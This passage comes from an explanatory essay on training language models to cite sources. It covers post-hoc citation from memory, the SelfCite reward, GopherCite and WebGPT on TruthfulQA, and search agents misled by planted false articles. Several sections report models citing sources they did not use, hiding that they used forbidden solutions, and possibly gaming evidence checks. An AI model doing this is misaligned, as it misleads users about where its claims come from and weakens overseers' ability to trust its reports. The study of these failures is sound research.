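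Command R+ also cites about three documents per statement on average, so it can add the altered passage without dropping the others. In the Apollo Creed example, the two original citations may have been faithful. The test shows that the model attaches some citations by matching words. This is what one would expect if it answered from memory, but it could also match words after reading the right passage.

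Another worry is that adding the phrase to a relevant passage might make the passage support the claim. Wallat and colleagues checked by giving the model only the altered passage. In the 57% condition, it reproduced the phrase in 57 of the 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had all the passages it originally cited. So in most cases neither the altered passage nor the originally cited passages were enough to produce the claim. The result for the original passages surprised the researchers and may partly reflect how much the model's answers vary when its input changes.

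There is also evidence of word matching in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, identified the parts of the model that determine whether it adds a citation to a factual answer. They concluded that the decision relies heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the passage mention the same person or thing.

### Lower figures from later experiments

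Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. They copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage that it hadn't cited. They also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

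The citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. These figures could differ from 57% because of the model, the citation format or the way of counting, since Khan and Bhuyan kept every case in the denominator. They acknowledge that the result could also be explained by the model following instructions, because the prompt told it to answer from the passages and the altered passage now contained the answer's words.

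They ran the same test on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None was clearly better than the original model, and R-Search was worse on RAGTruth by 3.0 points. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven points, and the agents received fixed passages instead of searching for their own. None of the agents was trained with an attribution reward for its citations, so the effect of such a reward on these rates is still unknown.

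In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether answers come from memory. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles. If a bridge's date is changed from 1932 to 1962 and the model still answers 1932, it must have used its memory.

On ASQA, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share also depended on how implausible the false date was. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 4.6% when the date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers.

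Entailment models did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from the rest. Abbas and colleagues say this happens because a model citing post hoc picks a passage that agrees with the answer it already has. That is right in ordinary use, where even a perfect entailment model would accept the citation. But it doesn't explain their result, because they had removed the original number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for answers from memory contained the number in the answer, so a good entailment model should have rejected them all. The experiment therefore also shows that these models easily overlook a changed date.

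### Rewarding dependence on the source

A reward can include information about dependence if the training system removes a cited passage and measures how the model's output changes. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, build a reward from the model's own probabilities, with no human labels. If $r$ is a statement, $C$ is all the text supplied to the model, and $E$ is the cited part, they calculate

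$$\text{drop} = \log P(r \mid C) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$
$$\text{hold} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C)$$

The drop is large if the statement becomes much less probable without the cited text, and the hold is high if the cited text alone keeps the statement probable. The reward is their sum, in which $\log P(r \mid C)$ cancels out:

$$\text{reward} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

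Suppose the statement is "The town pool is 25 metres long" and only one page gives the length. Given all the pages, the model assigns the statement a probability of 0.8. Without that page the probability is 0.02, and with only that page it is 0.9. The drop is ln(0.8/0.02) = 3.69 and the hold is ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12, so the reward for citing the page is 3.81. The table compares this citation with others, using invented probabilities.

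| Situation | Cited text | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page gives the pool's length | That page | 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| One page gives the pool's length | The ticket prices | 0.02 | 0.8 | −3.69 |
| Two pages give the pool's length | One of them | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Two pages give the pool's length | Both | 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
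| The model already knows that Canberra is the capital | A page that states it | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| The model already knows that Canberra is the capital | A page about ferries in Sydney | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

The reward works well when one page contains a fact that the model doesn't know. When two pages contain it, removing one leaves the other, so correctly citing just one earns almost nothing and the model gets a higher reward for citing both. When the model already knows the fact, the right page earns almost the same reward as an irrelevant one. The right page would score just as low even if the model had taken the answer from it, because the test measures whether the model needed the page.

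That difference is large in practice. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages. When given an edited passage, it still followed the edit for 191 of them. In many of these cases, removing the passage would wrongly suggest that the model didn't depend on it. Across their six models, removal tests scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at identifying answers that came from memory, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the model's predictions at the exact position of the number, with and without all the passages, worked better, averaging 0.79. But even that was too inaccurate to make flagging individual citations worthwhile when false alarms are as bad as misses.

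SelfCite does well on citation F1, the usual measure. The system samples ten possible citations for each statement, keeps the one with the highest reward, and uses the improved answers for preference training. Starting from a model that had already learned to cite, this training raised F1 from 73.8% to 77.9% on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Selecting among ten citations from the trained model raised it to 79.1%.

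GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so these figures don't show that the model relied more on its sources. The method changes the citations while keeping the statements fixed, so it isn't designed to increase that reliance. A claim the model wrote from memory stays in the answer and is given the best-matching citation available.

The reward also tends to select slightly longer citations, and a model trained on those selections learned to cite more text. Its citation precision on HotpotQA was 62.9%. Precision was 82.3% when the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected answers so that length no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

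Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their test into a penalty. During training, a program would copy a phrase into an uncited passage, run the model again, and lower the reward if the citation moved. They haven't tried it. It would probably discourage crude word matching, but a model that answers from memory and then carefully chooses a passage that supports the claim would avoid the penalty.

### Telling the reward model what influenced the answer

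Explanations have a similar problem, because a reward model given only the text of an explanation can't detect whether it describes how the language model reached its answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

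To correct this, the researchers ran the model again without the solution. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the book, and then the reward model scored it. They did the same in a second task, where the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a profession. For that rerun, they replaced the profession with a neutral word.

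In the pronoun task, ordinary preference training raised the share of misleading explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. With the added admissions, the share was 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the rule for adding them. The method helped little in the maths task, where the share after the same training was 27.2% with the ordinary reward model and 28.3% or 23.6% with the admissions.

The idea could carry over to citations. A program could remove the cited passage, run the model again, and tell the reward model if the answer stayed the same. Ferreira and colleagues didn't test this, and I expect it to work less well than in their experiments. They were trying to detect hidden influences, and a changed answer is fairly strong evidence of one. Detecting a post-hoc citation means showing that the source had no influence, and an unchanged answer is weak evidence of that, because another passage or the model's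 memory could have produced the same answer after the source was removed. The reward model would also have to score answers higher when the cited sources influenced them, and it may not.

### Does it matter to someone checking the claim?

If a source establishes a claim, it matters very little to a reader who checks it whether the model used it to write the answer. People often write down something they know and then look up a reference, and the reference is still useful. Some developers add citations after drafting. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with citing while writing and found a trade-off between how much of an answer the citations cover and how often they are correct. They also found that retrieval was the main influence on citation quality in both approaches.

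Abbas and colleagues go further and argue that a passage which merely agrees with a claim can't confirm it. That seems too strong. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily the model could have found a supporting passage if the claim had been false. Suppose 80% of a model's claims from memory are true, and it finds support for 90% of the true ones. If it finds support for only 5% of the false ones, perhaps because it searches just a few reliable documents, then about 99% of its supported claims are true. If it searches the whole web for agreement and finds support for 40% of the false ones, then 90% of its supported claims are true. Post-hoc citations are evidence in both cases, but they are weaker when the model can keep searching until it finds a passage that agrees.

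Where an answer came from matters more to people who don't open the source. They may trust an answer because it cites a medical journal, even though the model answered from memory. Wallat and colleagues suggest that claims made from memory should have no citation or should name the model's memory as their source, as in the RAEL format. An answer's origin also matters to whoever maintains the documents. If a hospital corrects a dose in its guidelines, an assistant that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose while citing the corrected page.

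## Supported claims that are false

A model that writes only what its sources support will still repeat their mistakes. Few of the training experiments measured whether attribution rewards make answers more truthful. Among models trained with such rewards, GopherCite gave fewer truthful answers than its base model, WebGPT gave more, and a small model rewarded for citation scores gave about as many. None of these experiments varied only the reward.

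### GopherCite on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it describes the literal truth about the real world, and as informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. For example, "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative.

Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In the usual interface, raters saw each answer with its quotation and decided whether it was plausible and supported. In the second, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and decided whether it was truthful and informative.

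| System | Plausible and supported | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a prompt | not rated | 31.0 | 82.2 | 21.2 |
| GopherCite, best-of-16 | 59.3 | 22.4 | 96.9 | 22.2 |

At least 36.9% of the answers were false but passed the test for support, or about three in five of the answers that passed. Both shares would be higher if any truthful answer was not also plausible and supported.

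Truthfulness fell from 31.0% with Gopher to 22.4% with GopherCite. The difference comes from answers that were truthful but uninformative, which made up about 10% of Gopher's answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's. GopherCite attempts nearly every question unless the operator sets a threshold below which it says "I don't know". If only informative answers count, the two systems are about equally truthful, at 21.2% and 22.2%, so the citations neither reduced truthfulness nor improved it.

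This test used the supervised model, with the reward model choosing the best of 16 answers. Menick and colleagues don't report TruthfulQA scores for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

### Red Bull and *Fahrenheit 451*

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the hero of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn outlawed books. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

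GopherCite's raters had instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest they saw that these claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues explain that the training data contained no such cases, so they didn't notice the problem when they checked the quality of the ratings. They think that paying more attention to metaphor, satire and fiction would reduce the problem, and that people or models could search for questions that provoke such errors.

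Even with better instructions, a model may find nothing to quote in support of the true answer. People rarely write that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, because nobody believes that it can. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain a person typically uses. It answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the belief that we use only ten percent. That article exists because many people hold the belief, so a common misconception can be easier to correct with a quotation than a joke that nobody believes.

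The reward model makes this worse when it chooses among candidate answers. "Wings" comes with a genuine quotation that matches the question almost word for word, while "nothing, that's only a slogan" comes with none that denies the claim. A model could answer "caffeine" and quote the ingredients, but the wording of the question points to the slogan. Menick and colleagues conclude that the format gives raters a reason to misread their instructions, and they suggest letting the model also argue from common sense.

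### WebGPT on the same questions

Nakano and colleagues report that the largest WebGPT answered 75% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and 54% both truthfully and informatively. People do better, but WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures at every model size, whichever of two prompts GPT-3 was given. With one of those prompts, the largest GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. With the other prompt, GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. WebGPT's answer was that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you.

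Nakano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false statement. An *imitative* falsehood is one that the training objective encourages, such as a misconception that is common in the model's training text. A *non-imitative* falsehood occurs when the model fails to achieve its training objective, and most hallucinations are of this kind. TruthfulQA mainly tests for imitative falsehoods. Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT produces fewer imitative falsehoods because it has an incentive to prefer reliable sources, partly from Bing's filtering and partly from the raters' instructions.

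GopherCite's developers didn't try to screen out untrustworthy pages, which could explain some of the difference between the two systems. But GopherCite also used a commercial search engine, and WebGPT didn't seem to learn much of the detail in the raters' judgements about sources. Two other differences may matter as much. WebGPT wrote its own searches and could leave an unhelpful page. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google unchanged, and a search for what Red Bull gives you will naturally find the slogan. WebGPT's raters could also accept common knowledge without a reference, so an uncited denial could win a comparison.

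The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable in any case. Raters scored GopherCite and Gopher in the same way, but people scored WebGPT's answers and an automatic metric scored GPT-3's. Nakano and colleagues defend this because the metric closely tracks human judgement for GPT-3's answers and was never meant for answers like WebGPT's. They also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence. This left about 3% of the answers from the three model sizes empty, and an empty answer counts as truthful. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative avoids that problem, and WebGPT still scores much higher than GPT-3 on it (54% against 22%).

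The reward may also explain little of WebGPT's lead over GPT-3. GPT-3 had no access to the web, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reading pages from the benefit of training on raters' judgements of evidence.

### More support, about the same accuracy

Huang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they tested LLaMA-2-7B before and after training it with citation rewards. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model hadn't trained on, they measured the share of sentences that its citations supported and used FActScore to automatically estimate the share of claims that were factual. The reward did not include factual accuracy.

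| System | Sentences with support (%) | Claims that are factual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 19.63 | 82.77 |
| After distillation from ChatGPT | 51.33 | 83.46 |
| After training on the rewards | 66.12 | 83.78 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 56.98 | 85.83 |

The rewards raised support by almost 15 points and the factual score by 0.3. Over all of training, support more than tripled while the factual score rose by one point.

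These numbers make sense if many of the sentences were already true but had no supporting citation. The distilled model's claims were 83% factual, but its citations supported only about half of its sentences. Such a model can earn more reward by citing a better passage for a true sentence, without changing the sentence. It can also drop sentences it can't support, and the final model wrote 14% fewer sentences than the distilled one. If the sentences it dropped were about as accurate as those it kept, the factual score would stay the same.

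The factual score may also miss a real but modest improvement, since it differs by only three points across four systems of very different quality, including ChatGPT. Still, it shows no sign that the reward improved or harmed accuracy. The final model's answers contain about as many errors per claim as before, but they give readers more help in finding them.

### When search returns bad pages

WebGPT sometimes quoted very poor sources. One TruthfulQA question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT began its answer by affirming that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that the model struggled because it had trained on ordinary questions from Reddit, not on questions designed to mislead.

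Later experiments planted misleading pages. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, all about invented people, companies and events. They discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching. They gave 43% of the websites low credibility, so even ordinary searches could return false claims. In the second condition, they also put a detailed, plausible but false article, with invented statistics or studies, at the top of the first search results. The agents could still search and read everything else, with up to 100 rounds of tool use. The table gives accuracy in percent.

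| Model | Ordinary search | One false article ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

Two smaller models failed almost completely in both conditions. The agents hardly reacted to the conflict between the planted article and the others. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence stayed high even though their accuracy fell sharply. GPT-4o once answered a question about technical standards after six tool calls, citing standards that existed only in the planted article.

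People using the same search tool got 98% right in the ordinary condition and 93% with the planted article. Those figures come from a small sample from one of the four worlds, and Shah and Ozgur use them only to show that the questions were answerable. All six models came from OpenAI, the newest was GPT-5, and each had a plain prompt that didn't tell it to cross-check. Newer models, or a prompt that requires a second source, might do much better.

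An attribution reward would have counted GPT-4o's answer about the standards as supported, since the page it cited did contain the claim. Huang and colleagues' reward would give 0.4 to a sentence that repeats the false article with one citation, and 0.6 to a true sentence with two citations if each page supports the sentence by itself. In Shah and Ozgur's worlds, the true claims appeared in several independent articles, while the planted claims typically appeared in only one, so a reward that increases with extra supporting citations would slightly favor true claims. On the real web, many sites copy the same story, so a false claim can get supporting citations just as easily.

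A source can mislead without containing anything false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then added documents with true evidence for the rewritten questions to the collection that the agents searched. For example, the original question might ask who won the women's race in 2019, while the added document reports the men's race. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3, and in every combination some agents gave the answer to the rewritten question. The effect was stronger when the document appeared later or looked more like a direct answer. If the agent writes "Smith won the 2019 race" and cites the report, an entailment model may well accept the sentence because it leaves out the word "women's". Rashkin and colleagues' rule of first rewriting each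 sentence to stand alone would catch the mistake, provided that the rewriter checks the question.

Agents can be misled even when nobody has planted false evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that credible-looking but misleading material already on the web leads research agents to false conclusions. None of these three studies compared agents trained with and without an attribution reward, so they don't show whether such rewards make agents more or less easily misled.

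### Cherry-picked evidence and contested questions

An answer can mislead even when every quotation in it is accurate and comes from a respectable source. Menick and colleagues give the example of a model that cites one study for a claim when several others failed to replicate it. A rater who doesn't know about the other studies has no reason to object. The reward depends on the evidence the model selected, so the model isn't penalized for leaving out the failed replications, and an answer that mentions them may lose the comparison if they make it less convincing.

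On questions where society has reached no agreement, the equivalent mistake is to present one view as fact. Menick and colleagues add that a model can present the majority's opinion as fact, and that the usual ways of cleaning up rating data make this worse. If three raters disagree and the majority's verdict becomes the label, the reward model's training data doesn't show the disagreement. GopherCite's developers kept only raters who mostly agreed with them, which is reasonable for factual questions but riskier for political ones.

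Some questions invite one-sided evidence. Nakano and colleagues noticed that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, and they tested this with 60 questions about well-known conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. For each topic they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming version. For the moon landing, the sceptical question was whether it could really be fake, the neutral one was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it.

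WebGPT models of three sizes answered all 60 questions. The researchers checked the central or specific claims in each answer, and marked the answer inaccurate if more than about a quarter of those claims couldn't be easily verified. At all three sizes, the affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often. But the models, especially the larger ones, refuted the mistaken belief more often than they endorsed it, and there was no clear evidence that the wording of the question changed this. The researchers call the accuracy result suggestive and the sample too small for firm conclusions.

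Rewarding supported claims can still reward false ones. Someone who asks why the government faked the moon landing will find pages that give reasons, and each reason passes the "according to" test. An entailment model misses the false premise because it compares the answer's sentences with the passages and doesn't check the question.

Selection can also distort an answer on a harmless subject. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from the imitation model, before any use of the reward. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but two of these meant no standard *American* wedding. One of those two had the highest reward, so best-of-64 would have returned it, though each of its sentences may have had a good source.

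### Readers trust cited answers more

A false answer does more harm if the reader believes it. Nakano and colleagues point out that WebGPT makes fewer false statements than GPT-3 but sounds more authoritative, partly because it cites sources. They warn that this could lead people to over-rely on its answers because of *automation bias*, the well-documented tendency to trust automated advice too much. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a way to train search agents to recognise when their evidence is insufficient, similarly cautions that people may check answers less as they become more reliable and coherent. This matters most when the retrieved pages are biased or out of date.

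Both warnings are arguments without measurements behind them. Some invented numbers show when citations would backfire. Suppose that 30 of 100 uncited answers are wrong, and that readers check 60% of answers and catch every error in the ones they check. Then 12 wrong answers get through. If citations reduce the wrong answers to 20 but readers now check only 30%, 14 get through, even though the system is more accurate. If citations made checking so easy that readers still checked 60%, only 8 would get through.

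It matters a great deal whether people open the sources, and a training reward can influence that only by making the evidence quick to read. GopherCite's short quotations have this advantage. A reader who sees "Red Bull's slogan is 'it gives you wings'" directly under the answer "wings" can tell without further research that the answer comes from a slogan.

### Rating the sources

The simplest remedy is to reward claims only when they rest on good sources. WebGPT's raters judged how trustworthy sources were, but the reward model was trained only on their final verdicts. Menick and colleagues argue that a fixed list of approved sites would not be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases and no list would cover every claim people ask about.

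Someone also has to decide what counts as a good source. Nakano and colleagues don't expect everyone to agree with their choices, and they want researchers from several disciplines to develop criteria that are practical and sound. They expect these choices to matter more as systems improve. A developer who trains a widely used model to prefer certain publications will influence what many people read.

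*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that detects contradictions among retrieved documents and estimates each source's credibility, and it reports a gain of 7.1% over hand-made rules. The system does this while answering questions and doesn't use it as a training reward. Training could multiply the reward for each citation by such a credibility score, so that a claim would earn less with a weak source than with a strong one. This weighting would not have helped in the Red Bull case, because a page that accurately reports the company's slogan is a good source on the slogan.

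### Debate

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both propose *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018. In the version relevant here, one model looks for evidence for a claim, another looks for evidence against it, and a person judges between them. If the first model cites a study that nobody could replicate, the second has an incentive to cite the failed replications. GopherCite's reward model receives only the quotation, not the page it came from, so an opponent could supply the missing context.

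Debate would also help with some claims for which there is nothing to quote. Menick and colleagues suggest treating a negative claim, such as "no US president has been an AI researcher", as supported if the opponent fails to find a counterexample. They think statistical claims need a stronger procedure, and that debate would help only partly with contested questions. An opponent can point out that people disagree, but how an answer should treat the disagreement is partly a social question.

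Neither paper tests debate, and a trial would have to weigh its drawbacks. WebGPT's raters already spent around ten minutes on each comparison, and reading a second set of evidence would add to that. The opponent may also cite an unreliable but convincing page, which would turn raters against a true claim. And if every available page repeats the same error, the opponent has no evidence to cite against it.

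### Rewarding independent sources and honest reports of conflict

One proposal, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), has been used in a training run. The paper examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. It found that 33.2% cited several pages that all traced back to one origin, such as copies of the same report, and another 12.5% ignored a conflict among the retrieved documents. The answers with these flaws were therefore mostly correct but had weak evidence, and a reward for correct answers would have given them all full marks.

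The researchers designed a sequence of checks on the question, the retrieved documents and the answer:

1. The main claim has a citation to an existing, relevant document.
2. At least two cited sources support it.
3. Those sources trace back to at least two independent origins.
4. The answer doesn't overlook a conflict among the sources.
5. If the sources agree, the answer claims neither more nor less than they establish. If they conflict, it attributes the disagreement to the sources involved.
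6. If they conflict, the answer also weighs their authority, recency and consistency.

An answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is the label minus one, divided by six. An answer that cites three copies of one news report fails the third check and earns 0.33. An answer that cites independent sources but ignores a contradictory document fails the fourth and earns 0.5.

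Zhao and colleagues trained a small reward model to apply the checks, then used it as the only reward for training Qwen3-8B. The documents stayed fixed, so Qwen3-8B could change only how it used the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps.

| First failed check | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No proper citation | 186 | 20 |
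| 2. Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3. Sources not independent | 123 | 172 |
| 4. Conflict overlooked | 63 | 110 |
| 5. Evidence badly combined | 53 | 123 |
| 6. Conflict badly resolved | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and twice as many answers passed every check. The researchers say this goes beyond learning the citation format, and the last row supports this. But most of the gain came from the two simplest checks. If the answers that passed those two had done no better on the later checks than before training, the mean would still have risen to about 4.02, roughly seven eighths of the actual improvement. Among answers that reached the fourth check, the share that overlooked a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%.

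An answer to a simple question can score low even when it cites the best source available. For example, an answer about a library's opening hours that cites only the library's own page fails the second check and earns 0.17. When all the retrieved pages share one origin, an honest answer can't get past the third check. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the honest ceiling. They look for answers above it because either the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to pass off copies as independent confirmation.

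They also state that the reward measures how well an answer uses its evidence, not whether the answer is correct, and they trained without any reward for accuracy. It would take a test like Shah and Ozgur's to show whether a model trained this way would resist a false article at the top of its search results. The training would at least encourage it to notice that the other pages disagree.

Systems can also handle conflicting sources outside training. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) estimates how strongly each retrieved passage supports the candidate claims and treats unresolved disagreement as uncertainty. Depending on the uncertainty, the system answers directly, gives an answer that accounts for the conflict, or abstains. It reportedly does about as well as the strongest comparable system on ordinary questions and behaves better when sources conflict.

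### Why developers still reward support

Rewarding truth requires a way to determine what is true, and most questions people ask an assistant have no known answer to check against. Raters who judged truth without references would reward whatever they already believed, which on TruthfulQA's questions includes the misconceptions it tests for. Judging whether evidence supports a claim depends much less on the raters' beliefs.

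Support is also usually a better sign of truth than TruthfulQA suggests. The benchmark consists of questions on which popular belief is wrong, so GopherCite's 22% is weak evidence of how it performs on questions such as where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from. If 95% of the pages that a search returns on ordinary factual questions are right, and the model reads them correctly, then about 95% of its supported claims are true. The false claims are concentrated where pages are jokes, fiction, propaganda or out of date, and where someone has deliberately planted false information.

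A wrong answer is also easier to correct if it includes a quotation, because people can trace it to a source, which they can't do with a false claim from the model's memory. The reader can see that "wings" comes from a slogan, and a developer who finds that many false answers cite the same website can block it.
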